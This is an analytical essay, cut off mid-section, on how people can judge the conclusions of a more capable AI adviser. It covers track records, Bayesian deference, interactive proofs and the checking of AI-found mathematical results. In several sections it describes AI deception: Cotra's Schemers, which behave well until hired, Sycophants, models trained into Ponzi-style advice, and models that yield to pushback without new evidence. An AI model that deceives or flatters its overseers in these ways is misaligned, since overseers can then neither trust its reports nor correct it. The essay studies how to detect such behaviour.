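# Can Humans Evaluate the Conclusions of a More Intelligent System They Cannot Fully Follow?

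## What does it mean to evaluate a conclusion you cannot follow?

To evaluate a conclusion is to find grounds for accepting or rejecting it. People usually do this by checking whether the reasons hold, but that may not be possible when the conclusion comes from a reasoner far more capable than the judge, the person who must decide whether it is right. AI systems now put people in this position on a growing range of questions. How much a judge can find out depends on the kind of question and on the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the system and the judge on that question. Most real decisions mix verification and deference. Verification is gaining grounds through one's own checks, beyond the word of whoever made the claim. Deference is adopting a conclusion because of who or what reached it, without judging the reasons oneself.

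Suppose a government has used an AI adviser for five years, and the adviser's forecasts of prices, trade and the movements of neighbouring armies have been better than those of any ministry or the general staff. A rival state is now massing forces near a strait that both countries claim, and the adviser recommends withdrawing the government's warships. The defence minister and the chiefs of staff think this would invite an attack. They have read the adviser's forty-page argument and can't find a mistake in it, but they can't follow all of it either. The adviser also recommends that the central bank raise interest rates by two percentage points at once, although unemployment is already rising, and the bank's economists think that is wrong too.

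### Conclusion, reasoning and source

The ministers have three things they could check: the conclusion, the reasoning offered for it, and the source it came from.

A conclusion often has consequences that anyone can check without knowing how the system reached it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc (2026) study how a person can review an argument from a large language model (LLM) that they could not have produced themselves. In one example, an LLM claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can check this by comparing speaker and room requirements with fixed records, without knowing how the model built the schedule. The recommendation about the strait has fewer consequences that can be checked before the decision. If the adviser is right about the rival's plans, certain supply ships should reach a certain port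 by Friday, and a satellite can photograph the port. But most of the evidence will arrive after the warships have left, too late to help with the decision.

Checking the reasoning means going through it step by step, but the argument a system writes down may differ from the process that produced its answer. Drawing on earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues point out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to that process, and that the working a model writes out before it answers can omit factors that biased the answer. So a minister who goes through the forty pages is testing the written argument, and learns little about what happened inside the machine. The check is still worth doing, because if the premises are true and every step holds, the conclusion holds, however the system reached it. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "verifiability without transparency" for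 deciding on the basis of checks on a claim's consequences or on a supporting derivation, without seeing the model's internal state. In mathematics, a program can check each line of a formal proof, but an argument about a rival general's intentions can't be put in that form.

The only thing left to evaluate is the source. This means checking how often it has been right, and on what sort of question. It also means checking its motives, or their equivalent in a machine: what its training rewarded, who built it, and who gains if the ships leave. A minister who audits the record and then adopts the advice has checked something real, but is still deferring, because the reasons for accepting the advice are about the adviser and not the strait.

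Failure at one of these checks leaves the others open. Withdrawal could still be right even if the argument for it has a broken step on page twelve, since people often reach true conclusions by bad arguments. An adviser with a terrible record, or one that the rival state built, could still provide a proof that any competent person can check. Ministers who can't follow the argument can still look at the port, so they lose only one of the three checks. Success at one check doesn't guarantee success at another either, since an adviser with a spotless five-year record can still blunder this week. In the case of the strait, all three checks are weak, because the consequences come late, the argument is too long, and the adviser built its record mostly on easier questions.

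### Predictions, causal claims and values

"Pull the ships out" also combines three claims. The first is a prediction that the rival will have two more brigades on the coast by the end of the month. The second is causal, for example that withdrawing the ships would cut the chance of war within a year from 20% to 5%. The third is a value judgement that a smaller risk of war is worth what the country gives up to get it.

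A system that takes in more evidence and uses it better will make more accurate predictions, and the government can count how often they are right. The same ability improves its causal claims, but these are harder to check because the government can't see what would have happened had it chosen differently. If it withdraws and peace holds, peace might have held anyway. Five years of good forecasts are therefore weaker evidence for "withdrawing will prevent a war" than for "the brigades will arrive by the end of the month".

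With the value judgement the case is different, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the adviser also estimates the chance of losing the strait for good at 10% if the ships stay and 60% if they leave. Withdrawal then lowers the chance of war by 15 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the strait by 50. Write W for how bad the war would be and L for how bad it would be to lose the strait. Ignoring everything else, withdrawal is the better choice when

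0.15 × W > 0.50 × L,

which is to say when the war would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as the loss. A minister who accepts all four probabilities, and thinks war twice as bad as losing the strait, should keep the ships where they are. A colleague who thinks it ten times as bad should bring them home. The adviser's record has no bearing on what divides them. In recommending withdrawal the adviser has relied on some ratio of its own, perhaps without stating it, and the ministers would do well to ask for it before they spend another night on the forty pages.

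The interest-rate advice has the same structure. It depends on a causal question, how far a two-point rise would bring inflation down, and on a value judgment about whether lower inflation is worth the jobs lost, and to whom.

The adviser could help with moral questions too. It might show the defence minister that a ratio of two is hard to square with what the minister said about the last war. But the case for trusting the adviser rested on its record, and nobody has a scored record on questions like this one, since nobody agrees on the right answers. That would be true even if moral questions have right answers and a better reasoner should be better at finding them. Zhang and colleagues build the same limit into their mathematics, which covers only statements with a definite truth value.

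In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who works on methods for supervising AI, rejects a bolder version of the objection, which holds that once a system reliably tells the truth, people can simply ask it what the right thing to do is. Shared standards for truthfulness seem attainable, but the people a system serves value different things, so no single standard of a good answer fits them all. There is also a gap between what people say they want and what they do want, and another between what they think they want and what they would want on reflection. Michael sees no known way to close the second gap. That should worry the ministers too, because keeping the value judgement in human hands gives them the right to make it but doesn't ensure that they will make it well.

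### Mistaken or misleading

So far we have assumed that the adviser is honest but can make mistakes. A system might also mislead by giving a bad answer when it could have given a better one. A judge who tests a few steps has some chance of finding an honest mistake, which occurs where the evidence is thin or the problem is hard, but a misleading system can put the fault where that particular judge won't look. As the capability gap widens, honest mistakes should become rarer while deception becomes harder to catch, so a better track record is less reassuring about deception than about error.

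Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) illustrates this problem with an analogy that many people in the field still use. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company using only a work trial or interview the child designs, without résumés or references. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of an instruction. The rest are Schemers, who have their own plans and want access to the money.

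Cotra considers three tests the child might try. The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy and choose the one that makes the most sense, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. The child could demonstrate how to make decisions and hire the best imitator, but a faithful copy of an eight-year-old's judgement would ruin the company, and a Schemer can imitate too. The child could also give several candidates temporary control and see who produces the best results, but Sycophants will produce results that look good to a child, and Schemers will behave well until they have the job.

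These tests are uncomfortably similar to the ministers' options. Asking for an explanation corresponds to checking the adviser's reasoning, and the work trial corresponds to its five-year record. Hiring the best imitator corresponds to trusting the adviser only when it agrees with the general staff, which would make having it pointless.

The analogy also carries over to the economic case. One of Cotra's examples is a financial adviser model whose training rewards it for making customers a lot of money. It may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, without any hostility toward them, because the returns look excellent until the scheme collapses. The ministers' adviser is telling them something they don't want to hear, but that only partly rules out a similar problem. Unwelcome advice is some evidence that a system isn't seeking immediate approval. It is weaker evidence that the system isn't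 seeking approval next year, when the results come in, and hardly any evidence that it isn't a Schemer.

Cotra offers the picture as an imperfect analogy meant to convey intuitions, and it is pessimistic partly because the child can check nothing, whereas the ministers can photograph a port. The post also reports optimists' replies. Some think advanced models will behave more like tools than like employees with long-term aims, which would make Saints, Sycophants and Schemers the wrong categories. Others expect that models can monitor one another. The reply that matters most for the strait is that rewarding honest answers where people can check them may well produce a model that is also honest where they can't. Pessimists expect training to produce Schemers more easily than Saints. The ministers need the optimists to be right that honesty will generalise, because the adviser earned its record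 on questions that somebody could eventually score, and they are relying on it for one that they can't score in time.

### A case from medicine

Doctors are already close to the ministers' position. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a *Science* study, published on 22 October 2026, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system's coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history, picks out what is significant in the physical examination, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

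The test cases came from a benchmark that *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced. The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals information as the human or AI diagnostician asks questions and orders tests.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone, so the study doesn't show how a team of specialists would have done. Because it was a simulation, it also can't show whether patients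 would fare better. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Those limits matter to anyone thinking of buying the system. For the question of judging, the gap in scores matters because it limits how often the physician is the one to believe. Suppose both percentages describe the same mix of hard cases. The system is wrong in 17% of them, so the physician can be the only one who is right in at most 17%. In that extreme, the system is the only one that is right in 64%. So when exactly one of the two has the correct diagnosis, it is the system at least 79% of the time (64 out of 81), and more often if they get more of the same cases right. This is an average, so it doesn't show whether today's patient is one of the exceptions. A physician who misses 64% of such diagnoses with the textbooks open is not well placed to tell from rereading the system's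 reasoning.

Conclusions are still easier to evaluate in medicine than in government. The journal's cases come with known answers, which made it possible to score the system, and with a living patient, a biopsy or the response to treatment will often show later whether the diagnosis was right. Questions of fact are also easier to separate from questions of value in medicine. A diagnosis is a claim of fact, but the patient decides whether to accept a risky operation for the sake of two more years of life.

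### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, the research field that deals with this problem, studies how weaker judges can supervise systems that outperform them. The term goes back at least to 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were mainly concerned with tasks where a person could judge whether a system had done well, but not often enough to train it on those judgements alone. Since then the emphasis has moved to tasks that people lack the ability to judge well. Michael's example in *Empirical Progress on Debate* is a long AI-written report on public policy, which people can't grade properly because they don't understand the science or the implications.

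Much of this work is about how to train a system by giving it good feedback on tasks that its supervisors can't do, so that the next version is better. But the ministers' adviser has already finished its training, and they have to accept or reject its forty pages with the staff they have, before the brigades arrive.

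## Should you defer when a better reasoner disagrees with you?

The ministers could do what the adviser recommends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case for this in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform people at almost every kind of thinking. Under Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, we should adopt such a machine's opinion whenever feasible, because on most topics its beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true. Bostrom makes an exception for topics on which we have good reason to think we know better, such as what we are thinking at this moment, if the machine can't scan our brains. We could drop even that exception if the machine has access to our opinions, since we could then let it judge which of them to trust.

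The principle is about what the machine believes, but the ministers know only what the adviser tells them. A minister who accepts the principle still has to decide how much of their own view to keep.

### Replacing your own reasons

The strictest answer is that you should give your own reasoning no weight. Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended it to belief. As Anne Baril explains in a review of the book, Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe the opposite. Preemption applies when you conscientiously judge that following the authority will give you beliefs that survive your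 own reflection better than those you would reach by yourself. Zagzebski counts even mindless things like thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, and someone with a good thermometer doesn't average its reading with a hunch about the weather.

The main argument for preemption is that if a source reliably outperforms you, anything short of full deference, such as balancing its answer against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate (Benjamin Lange, *Epistemic Deference to AI*, 2025).

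Suppose an AI is right on 95% of a set of yes/no questions and a person on 70%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions. If the person always adopts the AI's answer, they will be right 95% of the time. If they instead overrule the AI in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements, their accuracy will fall to about 89%. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the person can pick out the disagreements in which they are probably right.

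### The chance that the AI is right

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds in a single disagreement. Suppose that "yes" and "no" were equally likely before either party answered. The disagreement can then have come about in two ways:

AI right and person wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285

AI wrong and person right: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

The chance that the AI is right is 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. If the two had agreed, it would have been 98%. So a person who strictly follows preemption picks the more likely answer but loses some information about how much to trust it. A government might well want to keep its ships within a day's sail after a disagreement, when the risk of error is 11%, but not after an agreement, when it is 2%.

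So far the AI has been honest. Now add a 10% chance that it is deliberately giving the wrong answer. It is then right only 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, and the chance that it is right in a disagreement falls to 72%. More generally, write *a* for the AI's accuracy when it is honest, *h* for the person's accuracy and *d* for the chance of deliberate deception. The AI's answer is the likelier one as long as

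(1 − *d*) × *a* > *h*,

so the balance tips to the person when *d* passes 1 − *h*/*a*. With the figures above, that happens at about 26%. For an AI that never errs, *a* is 1 and the tipping point is 1 − *h*, which is the person's own error rate, here 30%.

| Chance of deliberate deception | AI right in a disagreement, if 95% accurate when honest | AI right in a disagreement, if it never errs when honest |
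|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 79% |
| 20% | 58% | 63% |
| 26% | 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 46% | 50% |

An uncomfortable consequence is that the worse people are at a question, the more strongly they have to suspect the AI of deception before their own answer is more likely to be right. A minister who is right 55% of the time should think the answer of an AI that never errs is likelier until the chance of deception reaches 45%. That doesn't settle what to do, because a 28% chance of being deceived or mistaken may be far too high when the ships can't come back.

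The formula uses the chance of deception from before the AI answered. The disagreement is itself evidence of deception and raises a 10% suspicion to about 20%, but the 72% already accounts for that, so a minister who doubles the suspicion before applying the formula counts the disagreement twice. The figure also has to be specific to the question. A Schemer, in Cotra's sense, has no reason to lie about next month's wheat price. A 10% chance averaged over a thousand forecasts could be close to zero for nearly all of them and very high for the one about the strait.

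According to Baril, Zagzebski recognises that believing what people tell us requires trusting their sincerity as well as their accuracy, and argues that we start with some reason to trust their sincerity. Her argument is that I naturally tell the truth unless I have a special reason not to, and other people are basically like me, so I can presume that they do too. It is hard to see how the assumption that others are like me could cover an AI system, whose dispositions come from its training.

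### What the calculation assumes

The 89% figure depends on even starting odds. If the AI's answer had only a one-in-ten chance of being right before anyone spoke, the figure would drop to just under half, even with no deception. Deferring regardless of what the advice says looks weakest in such cases. If a doctor with an excellent record prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should conclude that something has gone wrong with the doctor. But advice to withdraw from a strait is far less implausible than that prescription, and surprising advice is also the advice most worth having from a better reasoner.

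If there are many possible answers instead of two, both parties can be wrong, and the AI's chance of being right falls to about 85%, with about 10% for the person and the rest for neither. The calculation also needs each party's accuracy on questions like this one. If the AI's 95% comes mostly from easier questions and it is right on only 75% of questions this hard, its answer is 56% likely to be right when there are two possible answers.

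A person's errors are independent of the AI's if the person is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Independence matters far more when several people disagree with the AI than when one does. With one person, the AI is right in 86% of disagreements if the two never err together, and in all of them if their errors overlap as much as possible. Four people who are each right 70% of the time, and who all disagree with the AI, would cut its chance of being right to 39% if their errors were independent. But the defence minister and the chiefs of staff went to the same colleges and read the same briefings. If they would all make the same mistake, they count as one person, and the AI's chance of being right is 89% again.

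Most philosophical work on disagreement is about peers. Richard Feldman and Ted Warfield, introducing the collection *Disagreement* (2010), note that peers in the usual technical sense share all their evidence and are equally able to interpret it, and they leave open how far conclusions about such idealised pairs extend to real ones. On the equal weight view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes, two peers should split the difference. The ministers can't use this view to justify splitting the difference with the adviser, because the case for equal weight rests on equal reliability, and the same reasoning gives a more reliable party more weight. But the view also forbids begging the question, so a minister still can't dismiss the adviser's answer just because it conflicts with the minister's own. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) covers some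 unequal pairs too. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, and their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other does, and so on. Aumann proved that those probabilities must be equal, even if one person has much more information. It doesn't follow that the less informed person should just copy the other's first estimate, or that the number they share is accurate. The theorem also assumes that both people can work out everything their information implies, and the ministers can't do that with the forty pages.

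### Objections to complete deference

Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that replacing all of one's own reasons has problematic results. Lange collects three standard objections and argues that they are stronger when the authority is an AI.

An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows. Lange thinks people will tend to assume that an AI has already taken their reasons into account, because it performs so well and they can't see how it works. This is a fair warning about psychology, but it doesn't refute the track-record argument, since a 5% error rate already includes errors caused by overlooking things.

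A more serious objection is that people in a corrupt community may have learned to trust a bad authority, and preemption removes their means of finding out. An AI can also shape what its users read and see, and it shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that might reveal that a human expert is failing. Suppose the ministers' adviser had been excellent for five years and then began to go wrong. One early sign would be a change in how often it disagreed with competent people, and on what subjects. If the general staff had stopped forming their own views, they would miss this sign because there would be no disagreements to count.

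Lange's last objection is that people who defer give up their own grounds for belief and get none in return. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it relied on comes to depend on the AI and doesn't understand the case. This loss of understanding is real, but it doesn't necessarily make the diagnosis less accurate, and a patient might reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis to one the doctor understands.

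Some would say that an AI can't be an authority. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), AI tools have no expertise, judgement or responsibility, and trust in them should depend on their design and calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Whether an AI can be an authority matters for who takes the blame if the strait is lost, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, which would be the same for a thermometer.

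### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes treating the AI's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, the user defers by default, but holds back when the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself, or when there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors. The user also holds back when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with the AI, or when the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

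When none of these applies, the user defers, much as Zagzebski would recommend, so the two views differ in practice only in the exceptions. Others also take a middle position. Augusto Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower form of preemption, under which a layperson may rationally disagree in a limited range of cases. Jennifer Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), argues that no general policy is right, whether it is to add an authority's reasons to one's own or to replace one's own with them.

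On the earlier numbers, when a person and an honest AI disagree, the AI's answer is about eight times as likely to be right as the person's. A warning sign should therefore change the person's choice only if it is more than eight times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A feeling that the advice is rash won't meet that standard. Disagreement from a second AI that is also right 95% of the time will meet it if the two AIs' errors are independent, because it lowers the first AI's chance of being right to about 30%.

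In the strait case, the condition about domains probably applies, because the adviser earned its record mostly on other kinds of questions. Nobody has found a bias. The general staff disagree, but their record is worse, so they aren't a comparably reliable authority. Lange accepts that the standard is demanding and thinks few current systems would qualify for default deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

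Ministers are most likely to invoke the condition about unconsidered evidence, and it weakens as the capability gap grows. Suppose the defence minister dined with the rival's ambassador last night and came away sure that the rival would attack if the ships left. Suppose also that the chance that the adviser's answer is right would fall from 89% to 45% if it had not allowed for this. If the minister is 90% sure that the adviser allowed for it, the chance falls only to about 85%. To prefer the opposite answer, the minister would have to be almost 90% sure that the adviser had missed it.

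That is plausible for some evidence. The dinner left no record, so the adviser may not know about it, although it may have expected the ambassador to say something similar. The ministers may also know things about themselves that the adviser doesn't, such as whether the cabinet would hold together after a withdrawal. But the argument that withdrawal looks weak is familiar from histories of appeasement. A system that can forecast troop movements has almost certainly taken it into account, so a minister who weighs it again would be counting it twice.

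### Asking the AI again

Lange suggests giving the AI the overlooked reason and asking for an updated assessment. If the answer changes, the ministers need to know whether the evidence or the pushback changed it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered a question and then received a scripted challenge, such as "That's completely false", that gave it no new evidence. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% of the time and dropped it 15% of the time. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim least often, at 0.8%, and a small DeepSeek model did so most often, at 40%. An apology was a poor sign that a model had dropped its claim, since the models kept their claim in 59% of the replies in which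 they apologised.

The adviser's change of mind means little until the ministers know how easily it gives way. They could ask it beforehand how much a report like the ambassador's would change its estimate. They could also give the report to a fresh copy of the system without revealing which answer the minister favours. Neither precaution helps much against an adviser that is trying to mislead them.

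### Epistemic heed

Another proposal, the principle of epistemic heed, is meant for a superintelligence that is on our side. People should reason for themselves as much as possible while paying careful attention to the machine's opinion whenever they can get it. They first reach their own judgement, then compare it with the machine's, try to understand any difference, and lean towards the machine where it is clearly superior. The motive is Aristotelian, in that good practical judgement is part of living well and people lose it if they don't practise. Lange similarly hopes that conditional deference will keep experts from losing their skills.

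The obvious objection to heed is that if the machine is right, thinking the matter through yourself doesn't make its answer any more correct. Defenders reply that people still walk to places they could drive to, because getting there fastest isn't their only aim. That reply works for someone choosing a career or settling a quarrel with a friend, but it is less convincing when a mistake could harm sailors. Heed also requires people to understand the machine's reasoning, which they can't do in this case.

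Its first step is worth keeping for a different reason. The calculation treats the person's answer as independent evidence, which it no longer is if the person has already read the AI's answer. (People's tendency to rely too heavily on machines is a separate problem.) So the chiefs of staff should write down their view of the strait before they open the forty pages. After that, heed offers little help with the decision. A minister can suspend judgement about whether withdrawal is wise, but still has to decide whether the ships leave or stay.

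### Choosing between experts

The ministers may have to choose between the adviser and a second AI system that recommends keeping the ships where they are, without being able to follow either argument. Alvin Goldman wrote about this problem, in which a novice faces two experts, in 2001. John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust in an expert must be blind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman replied with five kinds of evidence that a novice could use: the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals', the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess experts, the experts' past records, and their interests and biases.

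The arguments lose most of their value as the gap in reasoning ability grows. A novice can still notice that one side has left an objection unanswered, but a system that reasons better than its audience is probably also more persuasive, even when it is wrong.

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. Asking ten copies of the adviser mostly shows whether its answers are consistent. Agreement from another developer's system is better evidence, though both developers may have trained on much the same text and rewarded much the same answers. If the second system is a copy of the first under a different name, its agreement adds nothing to the 89%.

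Expert appraisals don't remove the difficulty, because no human assessor can follow the adviser's reasoning either. Assessors can ask it questions with known answers, or hide a flaw in some data and see whether it finds the flaw. Their appraisal is then a kind of track record, with the advantage that they can choose questions more like the one about the strait than wheat prices are. Track records are probably the most useful of Goldman's five sources of evidence, since people can count correct answers without understanding how a system reached them. They are least useful against a system that behaves well until the stakes are high enough.

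That leaves interests and biases, which the ministers can investigate without understanding the argument. They can look into who built each system, how it was trained, who can alter it, and whether its developer sells to the rival state. None of this will show them directly what a system is aiming at, but it should change their estimate of *d*, the number that affects the calculation most. They should ask the human experts similar questions, starting with the admiral who would lose a command if the ships came home.

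## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

The ministers would have less need to estimate the adviser's honesty if they could check its answer directly. For some questions, checking an answer takes a tiny fraction of the effort of finding it. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them with pencil and paper could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would reach the smaller one on the twenty-fourth attempt. Someone told that the answer is 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, whether or not they trust the source. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second but finding the pair is practically impossible.

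Computer scientists call the class of problems that are easy to check in this way NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. One example is whether a Sudoku puzzle, on a grid of any size, has a solution. The evidence is a completed grid, and the computer checks each row, column and box. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

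The definition covers only "yes" answers. If the adviser says that a huge Sudoku has no solution, it has no completed grid to show, and nobody knows of any short evidence that would always prove the claim. Similarly, a navy can prove that a rival has a submarine in a strait with one good sonar contact, but it must search the whole strait to prove that there is none.

### Asking questions

A checker who can ask questions can use more than written evidence. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, 1989) introduced the interactive proof, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover and can reject false claims with high probability. The checker has an advantage because it can toss coins whose results the prover can't predict.

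In a standard illustration, a person who can't tell red from green has two balls that look the same to them, and a friend says the balls are different colours. The person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend will always know if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore give the person excellent grounds for believing the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

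In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class of problems is called PSPACE, and the result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, such as the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so writing it out could take more paper than exists. Yet a prover who knows that the position is a win can convince a limited checker in a conversation of manageable length.

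The method builds on earlier work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Suppose the prover claims a total for some formula's values over every setting of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1. There are about 10³⁰ settings, so the checker can't add up the values itself. It asks for the total with the first variable left open, which is a short polynomial in that variable. It puts in 0 and then 1, and checks that the two results add up to the claimed total. If the total was false, the prover can pass this check only by giving a false polynomial. The checker then replaces the first variable with a random number from an enormous range and asks the prover to show that the polynomial's value there is correct.

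For example, two different polynomials of degree three agree at three points at most. The false polynomial therefore almost certainly gives the wrong value at the random point, and the prover has to defend a new false claim about a problem with 99 variables. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the checker computes a single value of the formula for itself. If each random number is drawn from 10³¹ possible values, the chance that the checker accepts a false claim is less than one in a billion billion billion.

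That bound holds against any prover, so for these problems a more intelligent prover has no better chance of getting a false claim accepted. But the claim must be exact, and the checker must carry out its steps correctly, which is hard for a tired person.

### How an error shows itself

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with far less computation than multiplying them. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Suppose a system claims that the product of A and B is C. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times *r*. This takes about three million multiplications, and if C is correct, the two results always match.

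Now let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives the last number as 51. Four random lists are possible:

| Random list *r* | A × (B × *r*) | C × *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
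| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The same reasoning works for any size. If an entry in C is wrong, the coin for its column determines whether that error enters the total for its row. Whatever the other coin results and the other errors in the row, the total can be right for at most one of this coin's two results. Each check therefore has at least a one-half chance of detecting a wrong product. Ten checks have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing it, and they take about 3% of the computation needed for the multiplication.

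Random checks of a schedule do far worse. Zhang and colleagues have their conference organiser draw requirements at random and compare each with the records. If one of 100 requirements fails, a single draw misses it 99% of the time, and ten draws miss it about 90% of the time. The organiser needs 299 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, while checking the whole list takes only 100 comparisons. Avoiding repeats cuts the number of draws only to 96.

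Freivalds' test is fast because every entry of C affects the result of every check in which its coin comes up 1, so each check has an even chance of revealing a single error. This advantage doesn't come from the problem being mathematical. If one of the million entries were wrong, someone who checked entries at random would need to check about three million to get the same 5% chance of missing it, which is three times the work of redoing the whole multiplication. Someone checking the schedule would likewise find the conflict only by looking at that one requirement.

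Random checks are better at catching an honest adviser's mistakes than a misleading adviser's deception. A careless scheduler might leave ten conflicts in the list, and 29 random draws would then be enough. A scheduler who wanted to deceive would leave only one. Drawing at random keeps the deceiver from predicting where the checker will look, but the deceiver can still lower the chance of being caught by leaving fewer conflicts.

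Sometimes people can rewrite an argument to make its errors easier to detect. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows how to rewrite a formal proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols has at least an even chance of detecting a false claim. Nobody knows how to do the same for informal writing, such as forty pages about a rival general.

### Three ways of checking mathematics

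AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and people confirmed the answers in quite different ways.

The quickest case was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge credited Claude Fable, an AI system, with work that led to the counterexample, and thanked Akhil Mathew for prompting the question.

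The whole map fits into three lines of Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Writing *x*, *y* and *z* for the three inputs, its last component is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), this component is 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other two components also agree at these points, so the map sends two different points to the same place and cannot be reversed. The rest of the check is a short calculation showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

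Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a map of this degree could contain 1,329 unwanted terms, all of which have to vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust, and Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to succeed. Anyone who knew some calculus could use the check to confirm that the conjecture was false, but not to learn why the map works. Tao explained that in a post a day after the announcement, using the fact that a typical cubic polynomial splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways.

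A counterexample also disproved the unit distance conjecture, but nobody could check this one by arithmetic. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model proved that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε such pairs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε that small, the extra factor of *n* to the power ε doesn't reach 10 until *n* has more than 10³⁷ digits, so drawing the points and counting the pairs is hopeless.

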